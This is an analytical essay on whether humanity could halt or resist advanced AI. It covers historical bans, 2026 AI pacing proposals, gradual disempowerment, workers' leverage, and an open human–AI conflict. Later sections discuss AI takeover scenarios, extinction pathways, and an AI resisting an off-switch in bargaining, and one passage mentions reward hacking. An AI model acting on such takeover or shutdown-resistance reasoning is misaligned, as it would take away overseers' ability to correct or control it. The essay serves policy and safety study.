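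| Ban | Detecting cheats | Substitutes | Benefit forgone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Inspectors can check declared sites, but hidden stocks are harder to find | Conventional weapons | Small for most armies | Countries destroyed their declared stocks, but a few governments still used such weapons |
| Human cloning | Difficult, since a small laboratory could do it | Fertility treatment, donors, adoption | Very small | No confirmed birth |
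| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Fairly easy, from air samples | Other chemicals | Small | Production fell by about 99% |
| Slavery | Easy when owners held slaves openly, harder since | Paid labour | Very large for owners | No country permits it, but forced labour survives |
| Frontier AI | Possible for large data centres, harder for better software | Existing AI | Potentially enormous | No ban yet |

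Governments agreed in 1925 not to use chemical weapons in war. A treaty that took effect in 1997 also forbade making or owning them and gave inspectors access to factories and stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons in 2023. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, but its forces used sarin again in 2017. Most armies gave up little by complying, because gas is unreliable against soldiers with masks and they kept their bombs and shells. A government that expected AI to decide its next war would give up much more by agreeing to stop.

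Many countries banned the cloning of human babies after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, but the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration. These bans have apparently held because hardly anyone wants to break them. Cloning a person would be widely condemned and also dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. People who want children also have other options. The taboo would be weaker if cloning made money. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, revealed that he had secretly edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls, although most of his profession thought this unacceptable.

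The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked best. It restricted ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemical companies could sell replacements, rich countries helped poorer ones pay, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. American government estimates implied that the United States would benefit on balance from cutting these gases even if it acted alone, as in the version of the game with a harm of 7. Cheating could also be detected. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, other researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

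The abolition of slavery is the most encouraging precedent in one respect, because it succeeded even though powerful people stood to lose a great deal. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, while competitors continued theirs, and later paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. But abolition was slow and often violent. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolution, the United States fought a civil war, and Brazil did not abolish slavery until 1888, about eighty years after Britain's ban. Campaigners against frontier AI may not have that long. They are also mostly warning about future victims, whereas abolitionists could point to people who were already suffering.

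A ban on frontier AI would share a useful feature with the Montreal Protocol, because people could keep the AI they already had and lose only the improvements. Those improvements could include new medicines and much faster economic growth, so the sacrifice could still be larger than in any of the other cases. Inspectors could find large data centres from their buildings and electricity use, but would struggle to detect better software. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A ban that used that number as its threshold, as California's 2025 law on frontier AI does, would have missed them.

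### Promises and orders in 2026

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could make an AI company withdraw a model within days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Compact's *the ai apocalypse is already here* says the administration halted the distribution of models it thought dangerous to national security. The order to Anthropic was legally binding, unlike nearly everything that followed. But it lasted only 19 days and restricted who could use the models, so it did not stop Anthropic from building better ones.

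President Trump has used this power selectively and rejects a general slowdown. He answered Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee to oversee all three. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may do some good, since an independent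 auditor could expose a dangerous practice, but it does not limit how fast companies can build.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November goes further in principle. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could exceed each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They favour measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

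Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure a week earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. On OpenAI's main test, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Pachocki argues that this one number has tracked a remarkable range of abilities and will stay informative after today's AI tests become too easy. But he did not say precisely what developers would have to achieve before crossing the first limit, or who would check, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

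Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, at 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. IT之家 reports that Kaplan also expects developers to manipulate the measure, and to rely more on reinforcement learning if it is the only stage the limit does not cover. Flawed rewards in that stage can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what people want.

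Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, similarly think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing but worse than other proposals. Their example of manipulation is a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so predicts ordinary text badly and looks weaker than it is. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. These objections are about how to measure a limit. The two companies now agree that some limit is needed, which they did not a year earlier.

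Amodei wants a law because he thinks self-regulation cannot be enough when a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, he suggested that regulators should be able to block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model, and that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a stricter law that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Congress has passed neither proposal. Without a law, a pact between companies could also break antitrust rules against competitors agreeing to restrict what they produce. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this risk.

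Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay is modest compared with the company's recent acceleration. In November the evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that speed, a year's work takes six months, so a six-week delay offsets less than a quarter of the time saved. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, whatever example it sets on safety.

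International promises have been weaker still. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but he has no power to make them do so.

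### China and the size of the American lead

Chinese statements have been mixed. In September China dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance, as Alberto reports. They had some grounds, because Amodei wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping advanced chips away from it. On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that runaway growth in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. Neither the promise nor the *Qiushi* essay binds a Chinese company. The essay matters more as a sign of what the party's leaders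 may come to believe, since a government that thought AI more dangerous than useful would have its own reasons to stop.

American leaders are unlikely to wait for that. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that the obstacle is more psychological than technical. If every lead seems too small, the United States will always have a reason to speed up before slowing down.

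ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, published research and leaked techniques. An American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. This is a good reason to think that the United States could slow down somewhat without a treaty and keep its lead, but a much weaker reason to think that it could stop alone. Chinese developers would probably need longer than six or seven months to catch up with nobody ahead to learn from, but unless they stopped as well, they would eventually overtake the Americans.

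## Whether people keep the power to refuse as AI takes over their work

Even if nobody stops AI from surpassing people, people could still refuse to let it replace them by striking, voting out governments or revolting. All of these depend on leverage, the fourth step of the fight-back argument, and people may lose that leverage as AI takes over more work. If they wait for an unmistakable threat before they resist, they may have little left to withhold.

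### Why governments and markets serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of this worry. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep it that way partly through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly because economies, governments and cultures cannot run without them.
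3. If AI does the work and the thinking, economies, governments and cultures can run without people, and people's deliberate choices also carry less weight.
4. Some harmful behaviour already pays, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others. For example, money buys political influence.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, perhaps not even to keep themselves alive.

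A firm that has people check every decision loses customers to a faster firm that doesn't. A government that keeps human officials and soldiers worries about rivals that have automated theirs. This pressure to automate doesn't require an AI system that seeks power, which is how gradual disempowerment differs from an AI takeover.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody wants her work. Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

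Even a dictator needs people who will carry out his orders. In 1917 soldiers in the Russian capital mutinied and joined the crowds they had been told to suppress, and the tsar abdicated within days. An automated army would probably obey whoever controlled it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses whether military AI can leave room for human disobedience, and suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. Countries have a selfish reason to want this, since enemy soldiers could then refuse orders. But inspectors would find it hard to tell whether a person controlled a weapon or merely approved whatever its software recommended.

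*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents should operate through companies with human owners, gives a more optimistic view of politics and predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are good evidence for this view because they have political power without being economically useful. They do little paid work and armies don't recruit them, but governments in rich democracies protect their pensions because so many of them vote.

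However, pensioners live in countries that other people still run. If a defeated president refused to leave office, officials and soldiers could stop obeying him and workers could bring the country to a halt. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a country where nobody can make that threat. Elections would continue, but the government would lose little by ignoring them.

### What a strike costs an employer

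Suppose a firm spends $100 million a year and people do a tenth of its work, for $10 million. If no machine can do their part, a strike halts everything. If machines can do it for 20% more, the firm pays for that work at a rate of $12 million a year during the strike, and its total costs rise by only 2%. More generally, a strike raises total costs by the fraction *s* × *m*, where *s* is the share of costs that goes to people and *m* is the fraction by which machines cost more than people.

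| Cost of machines for the strikers' work | Effect of a strike when people do 60% of the work | Effect when people do 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can do it | Production stops | Production stops |
| Twice as much as people | Costs rise by 60% | Costs rise by 10% |
| 20% more | Costs rise by 12% | Costs rise by 2% |
| The same | No effect | No effect |
| Half as much | Costs fall by 30% | Costs fall by 5% |

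Workers can keep a lot of leverage even when they do very little of the work, if nothing can replace them. If only a few engineers know how to restart a power station, they can ask for almost anything. But if machines can do the work for 20% more than the workers are paid, a strike cannot win a lasting raise of over 20%, because the firm would then save money by replacing the workers.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A firm could break a strike of 100 clerks with ten managers and a good AI system well before it could do the work without any people.

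The calculation also assumes that the replacement is ready. If the firm needs two months to switch, a strike still halts it for two months, so a sensible employer prepares before the dispute. Britain's coal strikes show the effect of such preparation. *Fueling the Neoliberal Turn* (Smith-Nonini and Nonini, 2014) discusses the political theorist Timothy Mitchell's account of how coal miners gained a chokehold on production. In the winter of 1973–74, British miners used it to force the government to put much of industry on a three-day week. The government then lost the election it called over the dispute. By 1984 a different government had built up stocks of coal and could burn more oil in power stations. The miners were no less determined than ten years earlier, but the country could manage without them for longer, and they went back without an agreement after almost a year on strike.

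A general strike would be harder to break than a strike at one firm. One firm can rent extra computing power to replace its workers, but if workers everywhere walked out, there might not be enough for every firm. The price of computing would rise, and the 20% in the example might become 200%. Workers acting together could therefore keep their leverage longer than workers acting separately, if computing power stayed scarce.

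### Governments that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI with a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a natural resource, usually oil, rather than from taxing its people. Its rulers can keep taxes low, spend generously on supporters and pay the army well, and they have less need for educated, productive citizens. A government that taxed AI companies' profits could be in the same position.

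*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should start taxing AI before they lose their incentive to care about citizens. It also says that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudi citizens live comfortably, helped by public jobs and subsidies, but have very little say in how their rulers govern. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even food or energy because AI systems outbid them.

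Political scientists have argued for decades over whether oil makes governments less democratic, an idea known as the political resource curse. Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides its oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo therefore followed the same countries over long periods. They found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and in many of their calculations resources seemed to help democracy.

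*The big oil change* (2014) reanalyzed earlier researchers' data, which start in 1800, and concluded that they might be right that there was no oil curse before the 1970s, but that there has been a pronounced one since about 1980. During the 1970s, many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began collecting the profits themselves. This timing fits the theory well, because oil frees a ruler from depending on taxes only if he receives the profits.

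If oil makes rulers less answerable, they should become more answerable as the oil runs out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested this with 36 countries whose oil output per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic. That figure overstates the support for the theory, because democracy was spreading in much of the world at the time. Relative to the general trend among the 36 countries, the average gain after 15 years was about 9 percentage points on a standard index of democracy.

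The gain was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980 and about 8 points in those that peaked earlier, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Andersen and colleagues also found that government revenue fell after the peak, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. State violence did not rise in response, and it later declined. The theory predicts all of these results.

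This is good evidence that rulers who need their people more also answer to them more. However, a ruler who loses oil money needs more taxpayers and can also afford fewer soldiers and favours, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects. The comparison with AI holds whichever effect matters more, because a government with a large income from AI would have plenty of money and little need for taxpayers. Such a government might also be more secure than an oil state, because AI would not run out like an oil field.

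Established democracies have coped better with resource wealth. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada stayed democratic as resource revenues poured in, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. These cases suggest that a new source of income will not by itself end democracy in a country with strong institutions. But these countries all still needed people as workers, officials and soldiers, so they don't show what happens when a state no longer needs people in any of those roles.

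The theory of the rentier state also assumes that people demand more of a government that taxes them. *The participation dividend of taxation* describes an experiment in a large Congolese city, where the government tried to collect property tax in a random selection of 356 neighbourhoods. Only 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% where there was no campaign. But people in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points, or 31%, more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government.

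*Taxation without Representation?* (2017) reports that in experiments in Ghana and Uganda, roughly half of the participants signed petitions and gave money to scrutinise public spending, but did so no more often for tax revenue than for oil or aid money. *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* suggests this may be because people feel that all public money belongs to them, and because they may not notice taxes included in shop prices. de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) likewise found that taxes make governments more accountable mainly when people pay them directly.

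People who lived on an allowance and paid only sales tax might therefore demand a bit less of their government, though the African results suggest that many would still regard the government's money as their own. These experiments measured whether people make demands, but Kulveit and colleagues worry more about whether a government has any reason to listen. The oil states are more relevant to that question.

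### How one loss leads to another

People who lost their economic power might still protect themselves through politics. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments now want the taxes workers pay, but people living on an allowance would need the government and have little to offer in return. A hostile government could cut off their income. The payments might still be much better than poverty, but people would rely entirely on the state to treat them well.

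Companies could spend some of their growing profits on lobbying and the media. If that made politicians and the public friendlier to AI, rules would loosen, which would raise profits further. Tobacco companies spent money this way for decades to influence laws and attitudes to smoking.

Culture might also stop protecting people. Until now ideas have needed human followers, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful creed could survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues also imagine a milder outcome in which human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare this with the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have more ways to make and share their art but little influence over the states they live in.

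*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a later essay by one of the paper's authors, accuses critics of playing a shell game. If he says that people will lose economic power, critics answer that the state will redistribute wealth. If he says that the state may stop caring about people, they answer that democratic culture will prevent it, and if he doubts that culture will hold, they return to the economy or the state. He accepts that each answer is reasonable by itself, but thinks that all three protections weaken for the same reason.

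As with repeated attempts at resistance, the chance that the economy, the state and culture all fail people depends on how closely the failures are linked. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 12.5% when the failures are independent and 50% when they always happen together. The essay gives a good reason to expect some link, since a drop in the need for people would affect all three, but it does not show that they would always fail together.

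*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on a website for AI safety researchers, disputes that humanity as a whole would lose power. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems that follow their owners' wishes could invest the money for them, and governments could tax any money AI systems earned for themselves. The post therefore argues that power would probably end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. If AI does what people want, it argues, it is hard to see why the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. The post's rough guess is that this is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

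This is a good objection to the claim that everybody would lose, but it gives little support to the argument that humans will fight back. Someone who owns no shares and holds no office would have about as little leverage over a dozen human rulers as over a set of automated institutions. She could not force the rulers to treat her kindly, though they might choose to.

Even the owners may be less secure than the post suggests. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and that people can keep formal power after losing real control. The British government does much of its work in the king's name, though he decides very little of it. Another commenter replies that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II. This history supports the view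 that people who hold power usually fight to keep it, and also that they can lose.

### Jedlička's criticism

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, portray people as far too passive. He says that both accounts include only the feedback that makes the loss worse, in which automation gives companies more power and that power leads to more automation. In real societies, he argues, job losses also produce strikes, new parties and laws, any of which could slow or reverse automation.

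Jedlička's central point is that people respond to what they think is happening. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if falling sales were the real cause. Movements can grow much faster than the problem that started them, because a persuasive account of who is to blame gives scattered people a common cause. Jedlička's example is Marx, whose analysis of industrial society gave workers' movements a programme and so helped change the society he described.

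He expects AI to create opposing camps. People whose income depends on AI companies may become "AI-loyalists", and people attached to AI companions may join them. People who lose their work or resent AI's control over their lives may form a resistance. Many would be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation. As AI systems watch and instruct more people, more could join the resistance out of reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom.

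Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over its companies, and the United States leaves more to business. Early decisions in each place, such as whether companies publish their models, can be hard to undo. So he expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss that is "global and permanent".

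He calls what such scenarios leave out the social singularity. A technological singularity is a threshold beyond which AI advances so fast that it transforms the world. The social singularity is an upheaval that people cause because they expect that threshold. It can come first and help prevent AI from reaching the threshold. For example, millions of accountants and programmers who expected to be useless within five years might elect a government that banned new AI systems before AI could do their jobs.

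For Jedlička, protests and slow regulation don't count as fighting back unless they become strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Union contracts and local votes against data centres in 2026 fall short of that. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came closer, since both companies slowed work on future models partly because they feared what those models might do, but the pauses lasted only weeks or months.

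Kulveit and colleagues are not quite as one-sided as Jedlička says. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural norms that favour human control. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get round it. They also address differences between countries, arguing that if some hold back, the richest and strongest may be those whose people have the least influence. But Jedlička is right that they say very little about how a serious conflict over AI would develop, or who would win it.

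Jedlička's historical cases help him less. The Luddites and the Swing rioters did resist disruptive machines, as he points out, but he concedes that the direct impact was often short-lived. He also says his paper is meant to widen the range of possible futures, and he does not claim to predict which will happen. He notes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. Such a delay is a serious problem for the fight-back argument, because people who revolted late would have much less to bargain with.

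### Whether resistance would come in time

Both sides could be right if people resist strongly but too late. As a rough illustration, suppose the pressure people can exert equals the share who resist multiplied by their leverage. At first, 5% of people resist and leverage is 100. In one case, the share who resist doubles every two years, up to 80%, while leverage halves every four years. In the other, the share doubles every four years while leverage halves every two.

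| Year | Pressure if resistance grows faster | Pressure if leverage falls faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.6 |

In the second case, the movement is eight times larger after twelve years but has only an eighth of its original power. A social singularity could change this by making resistance jump. If 40% of people suddenly resisted in year 2, the pressure in the second case would be 20, but the same uprising in year 8 would produce only 2.5.

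Rising pay could delay resistance. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow as automation begins, then collapse before it is complete. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the share of American income going to workers fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and estimates that more automation would reduce the share further but raise average wages. If that is right, people will be getting richer while they have the most leverage, and many will see no reason to use it. But average wages can rise even when some occupations suffer large losses, so workers in those occupations may still have good reason to fight early.

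Some people favour action against AI before they have lost anything to it. In a survey reported in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought that AI replaces workers' skills, lowers employment and wages, and benefits only firms. These were also the respondents who favoured taxing and regulating AI and slowing its adoption. This supports Jedlička, because they were responding to a belief about AI, regardless of how it had affected them personally. But almost as many, 33.5%, thought that AI makes workers more productive and benefits both firms and consumers, so the political camps he expects might be fairly evenly matched.

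The same belief may also discourage people from acting. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) describes experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace workers, and others read that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement trusted democracy less and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI. A survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries found a similar pattern.

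These results give reason to doubt that fear of replacement will lead people to defend themselves through politics. However, reading a short text is a much weaker experience than losing a job. People who have lost faith in ordinary politics also sometimes turn to riots or radical parties, and the experiments could not show whether that would happen. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a later response to Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that public debate may already have deteriorated so much that people would fail to recognise the problem or coordinate against it.

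People could also try to secure new forms of leverage before the old ones weaken. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests giving every citizen a key to a portion of computing power that only that citizen can activate or lease out. Citizens could then withhold computing power as workers now withhold labour. This would hardly hurt anyone if citizens controlled only a tenth of the supply and companies could easily buy more elsewhere. Citizens who controlled most of the supply could stop the economy, but a government that no longer needed them for anything else would be strongly tempted to cancel their keys.

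## Whether people could win an open conflict with AI

Many who argue that humans will fight back count on force as a last resort if people can no longer win strikes or sway elections. They say that if AI systems attacked, armies would bomb the data centres or somebody would cut the power. This hope is reasonable while AI needs people to keep it running, but much weaker once it doesn't.

### Whether AI would fight at all

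An open conflict between people and AI may never happen. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that very powerful AI would have goals that conflict with people's. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc replies that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction. He compares AI to countries, which also plan far ahead, favour some people over others and come into conflict with those they don't favour. Nobody would conclude from this alone that a powerful country will wipe out humanity. A sceptic would ask which weapons it would use and why its leaders would want to, and Svarc thinks the case against AI leaves the same questions unanswered.

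Cappelen and colleagues also rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI system with almost any goal has some reason to seek it. Svarc accepts this but thinks it isn't enough to predict that AI would destroy humanity. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but that doesn't mean he should always seek more. The prediction would require showing that, for a wide range of goals, seizing power is an AI system's best choice even if doing so destroys humanity. A system might also want to avoid violence or defer to people, and those goals would count against seizing power.

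Svarc shows that Cappelen and colleagues have not proved their case, but he does not predict what goals AI systems will have. His comparison with countries is also too comforting, because a country cannot wipe out humanity without killing its own citizens, while an AI system might have no people of its own to protect.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, one of the three philosophers Svarc criticises, studies how a conflict of goals could turn violent. He starts from the fact that most conflicts do not end in war, because war destroys things both sides want. Suppose people and AI systems dispute something worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of it, and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 80, or 40, to each side, so both do better from any deal that gives each more than 40.

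A deal becomes impossible if the two sides disagree too much about who would win. Suppose they have 100 to share. People who are certain of victory will refuse anything less than 80, and AI systems that put their own chances at 50% will refuse anything less than 40, so no split satisfies both. Goldstein expects people to be overconfident in this way because many of them assume that AI will always be docile. If he is right, the fight-back argument could help cause a war by making leaders certain they would win.

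War is also more likely if one side is quickly becoming stronger. Suppose people have a 90% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance next year, and whoever wins a war now keeps the prize for both years. Fighting now is worth 72 a year to people, or 144 in total. If they wait, AI will refuse anything less than 72 next year, which leaves people at most 28. Even if they got the whole 100 this year, waiting would be worth only 128. AI could promise to take less next year, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Goldstein similarly thinks a dispute over an off-switch would be especially hard to settle, because an AI system that accepted one would be weaker in every later dispute.

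Goldstein's model applies only to AI that is about as powerful as people. A far stronger AI would lose so little by fighting that it would have no reason to bargain, just as people do not bargain with ants.

### What people would have on their side

People's main advantage is that AI depends on them. They run the power stations and chip factories and replace the parts that fail in data centres. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a forum post, argues that AI systems would be committing "mass suicide" if they killed everyone, whereas people can live well without AI.

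Commenters on the post replied that AI will need people only until machines can do the mining, manufacturing and repairs themselves. One pointed out that Uber depended on human drivers and still tried to develop driverless cars. The post's author agreed that AI will eventually stop needing people, but expected robots to improve much more slowly than software. He also hoped that by then AI would be too wise and compassionate to harm anyone. That may be true, but it is a different argument, because people would have lost their practical advantage and would depend on AI's wisdom and compassion for protection.

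AI's dependence on people would also do more to keep them alive than to keep them free. An AI system that needed technicians would have a reason to keep them alive and make them work, much as Samuel Butler expected machines to keep people to feed and repair them.

People are also numerous, adaptable and spread over most of the planet. An open attack might unite them, because an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, while in a civil war each side usually has something to gain. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Hitler, although they distrusted Stalin before and after. But the Soviet Union had supplied Germany with oil and grain for nearly two years, and it joined them only after Germany invaded it.

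### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this by working out what AI could do with nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

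| Means | Main obstacle to killing everyone | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all farmland | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to reach them too | Uncertain, but possible |
| Gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide | AI would have to arrange production on a huge scale without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear |

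The researchers called the third result "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction: the intent to do so, control of key physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to survive without people. The last would be especially hard today, because if a disease killed enough people, the infrastructure AI runs on "would almost certainly shut down" before AI could reach the survivors.

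RAND's study is good evidence that extinction would be difficult, but people could lose a war long before they went extinct. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species, but few people would call that a victory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore separates extinction from two other outcomes, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human control. RAND's study provides little evidence about how hard it would be for AI to cause either of those.

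The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It points out that German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing did not win the campaign by itself, because the German army had already broken through much of the country's defences. Still, conquerors rarely need to kill more than a small part of a population. The Dutch could also hope for rescue by their allies, who arrived in 1944 and 1945, but after a worldwide AI takeover there would be no outside allies to rescue people.

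The Observatory also asks why a very capable AI would use only the three methods RAND studied. Such an AI might well find others, but no study could rule out methods nobody has thought of. The objection is therefore a reason to be less confident in RAND's conclusion, but it isn't evidence for the opposite one.

### Karnofsky's argument

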